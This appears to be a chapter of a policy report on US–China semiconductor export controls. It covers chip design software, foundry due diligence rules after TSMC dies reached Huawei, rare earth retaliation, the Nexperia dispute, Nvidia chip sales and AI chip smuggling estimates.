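An AI chip mostly multiplies numbers and adds the results to running totals. To design a circuit that does this, an engineer describes it in a hardware description language. The code looks like a computer program, but it represents circuits that all work at the same time. A simulator runs it on test cases to find mistakes early.

A logic synthesis program then turns the description into a network of logic gates, standard circuits of a few transistors each. Many networks can do the same multiplication, and the program searches for one that is fast enough without using too much space or power. Next, layout programs place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them.

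Layout is hard because every signal has to reach its destination within one tick of the chip's clock:

gate delays + wire delays ≤ 1 ÷ clock frequency

At 2 gigahertz, a clock tick lasts 500 picoseconds. If the software calculates that the slowest signal takes 480 picoseconds, the design passes. But if the real gates and wires are 5 percent slower than calculated, the signal takes 504 picoseconds, and the finished chip makes errors at 2 gigahertz.

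The software therefore needs accurate data about the factory that will make the chip. The foundry supplies this data in a process design kit, which contains the physical characteristics of its transistors and its design rules, such as the smallest permitted gap between two wires. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?* (Kleinhans, 2022) explains that foundries and EDA vendors work closely together to add support for each new process to the software. A layout made for one foundry's process won't work at another, so a company that changes foundries has to redo much of the design.

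Before a chip layout goes to the foundry, verification programs test whether it matches the original description, whether every signal arrives in time and whether any shape breaks the foundry's rules. If a mistake gets through, the company usually has to pay for new masks (the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer) and wait months for new chips.

The whole design process has more than 40 steps, and designers often combine tools from several vendors. A small company can therefore stay in business by selling a tool for one step. According to Kleinhans, only Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA cover every step for every type of chip.

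### Why customers keep needing the vendor

Customers usually rent EDA software for a fixed period. The program checks for a valid licence key and stops working when the key expires. Customers also need updates, because foundries keep revising their processes and old software may not support the new design kits. They need help from the vendor's engineers when a tool produces a layout that is too slow or breaks a rule nobody expected.

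New vendors of chip design software struggle to enter the market. Engineers are reluctant to learn a new program, and foundries prefer to work with a few vendors because each one takes a lot of effort. The established vendors typically spend more than 35 percent of their revenue on research, which a small company can't match in absolute terms. They also buy promising rivals. Synopsys had made more than 100 acquisitions by 2022.

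EDA software therefore matters more than its cost suggests. Kleinhans puts the world market at $13 billion in 2021, including ready-made circuit blocks that designers license, compared with more than $100 billion each for chipmaking equipment and foundry services. Cutting off China would also cost American EDA companies fairly little. China provided about 16 percent of the revenue of Synopsys and Cadence in early 2022, but more than 30 percent at some American equipment makers.

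A customer that loses its vendor can still turn to pirated copies of EDA software, which circulate with the key check removed, and an old version still works for the processes it supports. That may be enough for a company whose foundry changes its process slowly. A company designing for SMIC's 7-nanometre generation can get by with older tools for much longer than one that moves to TSMC's newest process every two years.

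Huawei has faced these controls the longest. It has needed a licence for American design software since it joined the Entity List in 2019, yet it has released new phone processors and several generations of AI chips. In March 2023 it announced that it had Chinese design tools for 14-nanometre chips, but outsiders can't tell how much of its later work relied on those tools and how much on old American ones. Huawei also has far more money and engineers than most chip designers, so a start-up in the same position might well have failed. Still, its record is strong evidence that losing the three vendors does not stop a large company from designing AI chips.

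### From new transistors to licence keys

In August 2022 BIS began requiring licences for software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current through a channel. In SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, the gate covers three sides of the channel. In a gate-all-around transistor it covers all four, which reduces leakage when the channel is very small. Chipmakers need this structure to go below about 3 nanometres.

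The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on this control in December 2021, about two months before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine made such agreements much harder to reach. Other member countries could therefore adopt the same rule, and it did not depend on an American claim to jurisdiction over foreign goods. Some members of the US Congress wanted to go further and require a licence for all sales of EDA software to China.

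Kleinhans thought the narrow control would probably be enough if the only aim was to hold back Chinese chip design. Whether it is enough depends on which chips are the concern. The control makes it harder for Chinese companies to design chips for TSMC's and Samsung's newest processes, but it doesn't affect the Ascend chips that Huawei designs for SMIC's factories, because SMIC doesn't use gate-all-around transistors.

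The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly closed this gap in December 2024 by requiring exporters to get a licence for chip design software if they knew that a customer would use it to design advanced chips for production in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that the December rule also clarified the controls on software keys. A vendor can extend a customer's use of installed software by sending a new key, so a licence requirement for the software alone would do little to stop existing customers.

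BIS has historically controlled software less strictly when it stays on the vendor's computers. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes opinions in which BIS found no export when a company hosted software on an American server for foreign users, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Chinese designer that could not buy a copy of EDA software might in principle use it this way, though other controls could still apply. The designer would also depend more on the vendor, because it would have no old version to keep using once the vendor closed its account. The November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres narrowed BIS's position but did not overturn it.

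### The cut-off of 2025

In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to the EDA vendors requiring licences for their business with China. BIS can impose requirements this way without publishing a rule, but each letter binds only the company that receives it. Letters were enough in this case because three companies sold most of the software.

The letters covered software under export classification 3D991 and related technology under 3E991. Exporters could normally send both to most Chinese customers without a licence. The new licence requirement therefore affected companies designing ordinary chips for cars and household appliances as well as those designing AI chips.

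Siemens received its letter on 23 May. It halted sales and support for Chinese customers and cut off their access to the restricted software and technology. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) confirms this by announcing that all three had resumed. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, and Reuters reported at the time that the company had told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders. Cadence was under the same restrictions. According to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025), the three companies together had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market.

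BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, as part of a deal in which China eased its curbs on rare earths. Synopsys (2025) said that day that it was working to restore access, and Siemens had restored access by the next day. The restrictions lasted 40 days for Siemens and 34 for Synopsys.

*Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* (Ning, 2025) reports that BIS lifted the controls on tools for processes of 28 nanometres and above. Siemens and Synopsys mention no such limit, and their statements are better evidence because the companies had seen the letters. Chinese companies on the Entity List still needed individual licences, as they had before May.

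Washington stopped most sales of design software to China within days, whereas restricting Dutch lithography machines had taken years of diplomacy. The restriction also covered Siemens EDA, despite its German owner. It was just as easy to reverse, which makes design software more useful for bargaining than a machine that the customer keeps after delivery.

The cut-off also did the vendors some harm. In September 2025 Synopsys blamed disappointing sales of its ready-made circuit blocks partly on the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new design projects in China. Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA vendor, had said in June that it planned to take advantage of the American curbs. There are no good public figures on how many Chinese projects stopped or changed tools.

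The six-week cut-off is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies could replace the software. Designing an advanced chip commonly takes more than a year, so a team halfway through a project would lose more time by changing tools than by waiting a few weeks. The negotiations between the two governments gave teams more reason to wait, and those with unexpired keys could keep using the software they had. A company that wanted to switch would have had to train its engineers, get design kits for the new tools and check that the tools produced working chips. Even with an excellent replacement, this would take much longer than six weeks.

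### The dilemma in restricting design software

Kleinhans described two ways a policy of restricting EDA software could undermine itself. Restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese vendors, who can then improve their products. The United States also has reasons to want cheaper, more open design tools, which could weaken the oligopoly that gives it leverage.

The American military research agency DARPA put hundreds of millions of dollars into open-source design tools, including OpenROAD. Medical companies and the military need small numbers of specialised chips, which commercial tools make expensive. Google has sponsored open design kits for 130-nanometre and 90-nanometre processes, so researchers can design chips without signing a secrecy agreement with a foundry.

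Kleinhans proposed that the United States restrict the tools for the most advanced chips while helping everyone design simpler ones, because open-source tools were unlikely to catch up with commercial ones during the 2020s. This reasoning is reasonable for an American start-up choosing a complete set of tools, but less reassuring for a Chinese EDA vendor. Designers can combine tools, so the vendor needs open-source software only for the steps where its own product is weak. SMIC's advanced process is also several generations behind TSMC's, so the tools don't have to be the world's most advanced to be useful for Chinese AI chips.

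So far, the three big vendors have kept their lead in China, but their share of the market there has probably fallen. It is about 70 percent, compared with Kleinhans's estimate of 80 to 90 percent for 2021, although the figures come from different methods.

In 2022 Kleinhans forecast that China's chip designers would become internationally competitive, that its EDA vendors would gain customers for older chips and individual design steps, and that none of these vendors would offer a competitive complete set of tools for the most advanced logic chips before 2030. Empyrean's progress fits the last two forecasts well. In 2022 it had a complete set only for analogue chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound. By 2026 it also covered memory, radio-frequency and display chips, but *华大九天收购奇捷科技，加速数字EDA布局* (杨, 2026) reports that it still had gaps in its tools for digital circuits, which make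 up most of an AI accelerator.

Empyrean is trying to fill gaps in its design software by buying another company. On 1 November 2026 it announced that it would take control of Easy-Logic, which was founded in 2021 and makes software for logic optimisation. This software rearranges a network of gates so that it does the same job faster or in less space. The price is 219 million yuan, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026). Empyrean already owned part of Easy-Logic and would end up with about 74 percent.

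Nearly 100 companies in China and abroad have used Easy-Logic's products, and its engineers have won international contests for EDA algorithms. The company is still tiny, with 2025 revenue of 32 million yuan and a loss of 19 million. Empyrean wants its technology for AI chips and for chips that stack circuits in layers, an approach Huawei is also taking. According to *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026), Empyrean's other recent deals were aimed at verification and at placing and routing circuits. These are large parts of the design process, so Empyrean still has major gaps to fill.

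Empyrean's accounts don't suggest a rush of customers after the 2025 cut-off. Its revenue rose 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 960 million yuan, or about $144 million (张, 2026, *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技*). Between 2021 and 2023 it had grown by roughly 30 percent a year. Most of the growth in the first half of 2026 came from services rather than software. BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024, which may have held it back, and fast growth is harder for a larger company. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that the cut-off had no effect.

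| | Early figures | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Empyrean's revenue** | $84 million in 2021 | About $144 million in nine months |
| **Empyrean's employees** | 687 in 2021 | 1,527 in June |
| **Complete sets of tools** | Analogue chips | Analogue, memory, radio-frequency and display chips |
| **Main gap** | Digital logic | Parts of digital logic |

For comparison, Synopsys alone had $660 million in sales in China in 2021. To catch up, Empyrean invested 411 million yuan in EDA research in the first half of 2026, about 73 percent of its revenue. It would have made a loss over the first nine months without one-off items, mainly government subsidies. A state-backed company can keep spending at this rate for years if the government considers it important enough.

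The leading vendors are also pursuing AI for chip design. Synopsys (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI in September to develop it. In July, Siemens agreed to buy Precision Innovations, which makes AI-powered chip planning tools (Hsiao, 2026). Precision Innovations has close ties to OpenROAD, so a member of the oligopoly is acquiring part of the open-source effort that Kleinhans wanted to support. AI may also help Chinese vendors, since copying the function of existing software is easier than inventing it.

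Kleinhans's forecast that no Chinese EDA vendor will match the big three by 2030 still looks sound for the newest chips, but less so for the chips SMIC can make. Kleinhans based it partly on the expectation that the October 2022 controls would freeze Chinese foundries at about 14 nanometres, so that Chinese vendors would need TSMC or Samsung as partners for anything more advanced. SMIC now makes 7-nanometre chips in volume, which gives these vendors a partner at home. SMIC has good reason to help them, because its customers are mostly Chinese and its own access to American software is uncertain.

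### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

EDA vendors know who their customers are but see little of the finished designs. A foundry receives the layout and makes the chip, so it should be better able to notice a forbidden AI processor, but in 2024 it became clear that seeing the layout wasn't enough.

That October the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend AI chip and found a die made by TSMC, which had needed a licence to supply Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei, and how the dies got from one company to the other is not publicly known. Patel and colleagues later estimated the total at 2.9 million dies.

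SMIC would need about 207,000 wafers to make that many dies, on the cautious assumptions used earlier, which give 14 working large Ascend dies per wafer. That is more than four months of production at its entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025. A single failure to identify a customer therefore gave Huawei a substantial part of what the equipment controls were meant to deny it.

The American rules at the time relied on foundries to notice warning signs. One sign BIS had published was an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A foundry that received such an order was supposed to investigate, whatever the customer said about the chip's performance.

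By a rough calculation, Huawei's dies could have stayed below this number. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that TSMC made on its 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. The dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measure about 665 square millimetres. At the same density, each would have 665 ÷ 826 × 54 billion, or about 43.5 billion transistors. The 910C combines two of these dies, for a total of about 87 billion, but the foundry wouldn't see that total if another company did the packaging.

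When BIS replaced the system in January 2025, it listed similar problems without naming TSMC or Huawei. It had found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just below the warning level and have someone else build it into a more powerful product. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might have a contract forbidding it to study the customer's design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from that file anyway.

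### The foundry due diligence rule

The new rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip designed or marketed for data centres. Unless the company can rebut that presumption, it needs a licence wherever a restricted AI chip would need one.

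There were three ways to do so. The first, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, applied when BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer. The foundry could then rely on the designer's datasheet or another statement that the chip was below the performance limits.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. About three quarters were American, and none were South Korean. Other designers could count as authorised if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and agreed to provide information about themselves and their chips.

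The second way was for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirm that it had fewer transistors than the limit, which was basically set at 30 billion. The third way was for an approved packaging company to confirm the number. BIS approved 24 such companies. In both cases the limit applied to the finished package, so splitting a processor into two smaller dies and joining them later would not get around it.

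Transistor count was a sensible measure because a foundry can estimate it without trusting the customer. The foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can estimate the count from the process and the area of the die. On the estimate above, one of Huawei's dies alone would have exceeded the 30 billion limit. But transistor count is a crude measure of AI performance, because a large network processor can have about as many transistors as an AI chip of the same size.

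For authorised designers, the foundry must also complete a questionnaire and send BIS a quarterly report listing the chips sold, their designer and the quantity. The questions include whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone appears to be paying too much. BIS put these duties on foundries because only a few of them can make such chips, while many companies design them. These requirements give the US government a record of who is ordering potential AI chips before the chips reach a data centre.

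BIS also added 16 organisations to the Entity List that month, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Sophgo was one of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has taken longer than it planned to check chip designers. Designers that wanted to remain authorised had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. After that date, a designer can remain authorised for only 180 days from its application, so a company that applies on the last day could lose its status at the end of June 2027 if BIS has not decided by then.

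Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce the requirement that chipmakers check their customers. Foundries could follow the rule only on paper if they thought BIS would never look at their evidence.

### Fewer ways to clear an order

A Chinese company could still use the transistor count under the 2025 rule. It could also set up a designer in Southeast Asia, hide who owned it and order AI dies small enough to pass. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, made much of this no longer possible. Most of the rule deals with data centres, but it also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

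According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a count from the foundry or packaging company no longer helps if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also says that the available routes depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

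| Designer of the chip | January 2025 rule | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia | Its own statement can clear the chip | Same |
| Authorised, such as a qualifying Taiwanese start-up | Its own statement can clear the chip, with reports to BIS | Same, but it has to apply for approval by 31 December |
| Start-up in Singapore without approval | A low transistor count can clear the chip | It needs approval, or the foundry needs a licence |
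| Company with its ultimate parent in China | A low transistor count can clear the chip | The foundry needs a licence |

Chinese companies are in the worst position because they cannot become approved designers. If 이's description is complete, the presumption now covers even a modest Chinese phone or car processor made at 16 nanometres or below in Taiwan or South Korea. BIS could still license harmless chips, but the foundry would have to wait for its decision. The earlier rule was meant to separate dangerous chips from ordinary ones by size, but the new rule relies on BIS to do this case by case for Chinese companies.

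The change also burdens companies with no connection to China. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count, 이 reports. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, including Samsung, which also runs a foundry. These six could lose orders from start-ups in the five added countries, or wait longer for them. BIS considers the burden justified because those countries present an unusually high risk of diversion.

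A Chinese company could still secretly control a designer in Taiwan or a partner country and try to pass it off as authorised. The foundry would have to discover the hidden ownership from documents the designer supplied. The quarterly reports give BIS a chance to notice an unknown company ordering far more chips than it could plausibly sell, which would have been a useful warning in the case of the 2.9 million large dies.

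The stricter rule may also help Chinese EDA vendors. A Chinese designer that can no longer use TSMC or Samsung must adapt its chip to a Chinese foundry's process, which means redoing much of the layout anyway. Trying a Chinese tool takes the least extra work at that point, particularly if the foundry has already worked with the vendor on its design kit. American software will usually still be better, but since 2025 customers have known that BIS can cut off their access to it with a letter.

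## 2025: China's counter-measures and the trade truce

In May 2025, the United States cut off China's access to chip design software because China was slow to license exports of rare earths. These 17 metals are used in magnets and in some chipmaking materials, and China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. By November 2025, China's controls on rare earths had helped persuade the United States to lift the software ban and suspend one of its broadest export rules. Huawei had no way to retaliate when it lost access to TSMC in 2020.

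### Licences for seven metals

China had answered chip controls with mineral controls before. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS extended its rules on chipmaking machines, Beijing said it would in principle stop exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which took effect the same day and requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium. The requirement applies to every destination, so European companies needed licences too, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains.

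The announcement covers metals, alloys, oxides, magnets and sputtering targets. The strongest common magnets are made of neodymium, iron and boron, and they weaken when hot. A little dysprosium or terbium prevents this, which is why electric car motors need it. A sputtering target is a plate of material inside a deposition machine. The machine knocks atoms off the plate, and they settle on the wafer as a thin film. Chip factories also use yttrium oxide to protect the inside of etching machines.

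Exporters could still ship the magnets with a licence, but Chinese law gives the ministry 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide, and many manufacturers had less than nine weeks of stock. Carmakers ran short first. The magnets are a small part of a car's cost, but a factory can't finish the car without them. In May, Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week and Suzuki paused production of its Swift.

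### The June understanding

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025 and agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days. Washington expected rare earth exports to recover quickly. According to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), the Americans thought China's slow export approvals violated the spirit of the agreement, and they responded by banning sales of chip design software to China. Beijing, for its part, complained about a BIS warning, issued the day after the Geneva deal, that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law.

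A second round of talks in London in June produced an understanding but did not immediately end the software ban. BIS lifted the ban on 2 July, as rare earth shipments began to resume. Trivium China thinks the ban looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy, because keeping it would have done disproportionate damage.

In the exchange, the United States withdrew its restriction completely, while China approved more licences but kept its licensing system. Chinese officials could therefore slow exports again without publishing a new rule or admitting the slowdown.

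### The 50 percent rule

The United States next targeted evasion of the Entity List. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it. BIS had to find each new firm and list it separately.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), in force from 29 September, automatically applied the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50 percent. The US Treasury has long used the same test for financial sanctions. Holdings are combined, so a firm is restricted if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, both firms are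 restricted, even though the listed company's indirect stake in B is only 25 percent.

Exporters now had to investigate who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise them for a forbidden sale even if they had made an honest mistake. If they didn't know the ownership share, they had to determine it, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence. A large minority stake held by a listed company counted as a warning sign. This closed a loophole, but it also restricted a great many companies that BIS had not judged individually.

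### China's claim over goods made abroad

Ten days later China announced *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which required companies outside mainland China to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods to third countries. The law firm Jones Day, in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), calls this China's first use of extraterritorial controls on rare earth products and compares them to the American de minimis, foreign direct product and 50 percent rules.

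The content test covered magnets, sputtering targets, and parts containing the magnets, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value. The usual American threshold for China is 25 percent, although BIS had already lowered it to zero for some chipmaking machines. A $150 million lithography machine would have needed $150,000 worth of listed rare earths to reach China's threshold, and might well have stayed below it because neodymium didn't count. A $2,000 spare motor would have reached it with $2 worth of dysprosium.

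A separate test covered listed goods made abroad from Chinese rare earths using Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology, however small the Chinese share of their value. MOFCOM would generally refuse licences for military users, listed buyers, and subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by listed buyers.

Under the notice, MOFCOM would also decide case by case on exports used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials needed to produce them, and on exports for AI research with potential military uses. For example, a Japanese company sending a scandium target to a Samsung chip factory in South Korea could have needed permission from Beijing, even though neither company was Chinese.

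China has few ways to inspect factories in countries such as Japan, so it required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration stating how much Chinese rare earth the product contained and what obligations came with it. A company that ignored the rule risked losing its supply of raw materials. Companies that complied would have told Beijing a lot about who supplies the world's chip factories. The Fudan University analysis objected to much the same one-way transparency in American licensing.

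On the same day, MOFCOM announced controls on five more rare earths, rare earth processing equipment, battery materials and superhard materials, and listed 14 foreign companies as unreliable, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. The official aim was to stop circumvention that let restricted materials reach military users. Beijing had probably begun preparing so many detailed measures before the American 50 percent rule appeared, but the rule gave it a good moment to announce them.

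### The autumn truce

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend the October measures worldwide, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals to American users and their suppliers, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy soybeans. The United States agreed to cut one of its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend the 50 percent rule for a year.

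The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the American promise into law from 10 November, six weeks after the rule had taken effect. The rule would return automatically a year later unless BIS extended the suspension. BIS expected the pause to save companies 245 licence applications, but that figure understates the rule's effect, because many exporters would have dropped customers whose ownership they couldn't trace rather than apply for a licence.

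Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export control measures for various items related to rare earths* (2025) lists China's April licensing system as still in force, with no end date. A general licence makes the system easier to comply with, but MOFCOM still decides who gets one. The White House was therefore too optimistic in describing the general licences as the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls going back to 2023.

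### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes simple transistors and diodes. They cost a few cents each, and a car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the 50 percent rule would have restricted Nexperia as well.

On 30 September 2025, the day after that rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give its economy minister a veto over Nexperia's main decisions. It said it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder. The minister denied acting for Washington, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the rule.

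After the Dutch took control of Nexperia's headquarters, China responded on 4 October by forbidding the company's Chinese operations to export. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that packages and tests the chips, the last step before delivery, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

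Other companies make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it, which can take months. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop work too. The Dutch had no comparable way to put pressure on China. The White House announced, as part of its own deal with Beijing, that Nexperia's exports from China would resume. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order.

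Nexperia remained split after the retreat. The court's measures stayed in place, and its headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. By September 2026, the Chinese side had told Yicai that it had found other wafer suppliers and rebuilt its supply chain. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because simple transistors are far easier to replace than anything ASML makes.

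In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). The Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed doing so (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

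The case is a warning for allies asked to act against Chinese companies. The Netherlands had the legal power to intervene, but Beijing could retaliate by disrupting supplies to car factories in other countries, and neither the European Union nor the United States had a plan to keep those factories supplied. An ally in that position depends on Washington, which has its own priorities, to negotiate a solution.

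### The H20 and the H200

Over the same months, the United States twice reversed its policy on selling AI chips to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the export limits of 2023. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the deal over magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

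In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the next month BIS changed its rules to review applications case by case. The H200 does more than six times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, and about twice as much as Huawei's best AI chip in 2026. The government would take its share through a 25 percent tariff, which Chatham House cites as an example of erratic policy.

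Lutnick tied the H20 to something China was withholding, but the visible return for the H200 was money for the US Treasury and sales for Nvidia. Supporters of the H200 decision also argued that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips are slower to move to Huawei's. This old argument for keeping a rival dependent only works if the rival agrees to buy, and Beijing's reaction to the H20 suggested that it might not.

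### Should controls be for sale?

Chatham House objects that allies can't plan around a policy that changes so often. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan invest years ahead, and two US administrations have given them contradictory signals about which chips China may have. The Dutch government justifies ASML's lost sales on security grounds. If Washington relaxes its own security controls in return for magnets and soybean sales, Dutch voters may reasonably wonder whether ASML is losing sales for the sake of an American trade deal.

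In September 2025 BIS wrote that national security required the 50 percent rule or a stricter one, but six weeks later it suspended the rule. Either the rule was less necessary than BIS had said, or the United States gave up something it needed because China had threatened U.S. factories. Both explanations encourage China to retaliate against the next rule.

The case for bargaining over restrictions is that China has a reason to change course only if the United States is willing to lift them in return. American manufacturers also needed magnets within weeks, and building an alternative supply takes years. On this view, refusing to bargain would have preserved the credibility of the restrictions but forced car factories to close.

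This argument works well for the software ban, which was six weeks old and seems to have been imposed mainly so that Washington could offer to lift it. It works less well for the 50 percent rule. The United States traded that rule for relief from Chinese measures that were only three weeks old, while the April licensing system, which had caused the original shortage, stayed in place. The deal gave the United States time, which is useful if it builds mines and magnet factories.

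Washington kept its controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, even though Beijing had asked for relief on memory. Nobody has measured how much the reversals on other controls damaged US credibility. The damage is probably greater when officials call a control essential and then trade it away than when everyone understands from the start that it is a bargaining chip. A compute rule would belong with the essential controls, because a data centre owner who expects the next trade deal to suspend it has little reason to comply.

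### The truce in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 but did not reach a lasting settlement. On 9 November, a day before much of the truce was due to expire, both governments extended it by only two months. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. China's own suspended measures also give it leverage, and they now expire at about the same time as the American ones.

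| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese export ban on 16 US organisations | April 2025 | Suspended until January 2027; exporters must still apply for licences |
| US 50 percent rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
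| Chinese claim over foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Postponed to 11 January 2027 |

The dates come from People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths*.

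Both sides have kept writing new rules during the truce. The American rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from the year's three summits.

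In October, China had proposed export controls on AI, biopharmaceutical and solar power technologies. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the controls could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. MOFCOM also said it would add 40 items in these fields to a list of items that exporters must register before shipping, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

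These controls give China much less leverage than rare earths do. Foreign companies can keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded, and American companies offer stronger ones. The controls would matter more if China stopped releasing its best models openly, because Beijing could then decide which countries may run them on their own computers.

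## 2024–2026: smuggled chips, location checks and firmware

American export law can stop Nvidia from shipping a restricted chip to Shanghai, but it has much less control over a chip that Nvidia has sold legally in Malaysia. Someone can resell it, and a few dozen servers fit in a truck. Congress has therefore moved towards requiring exporters to show where their chips are. Some researchers would go further and design chips to slow down or stop unless their owners follow the rules.

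### How many chips reach China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, so the study had to combine public evidence of smuggling with assumptions about how much went unnoticed.

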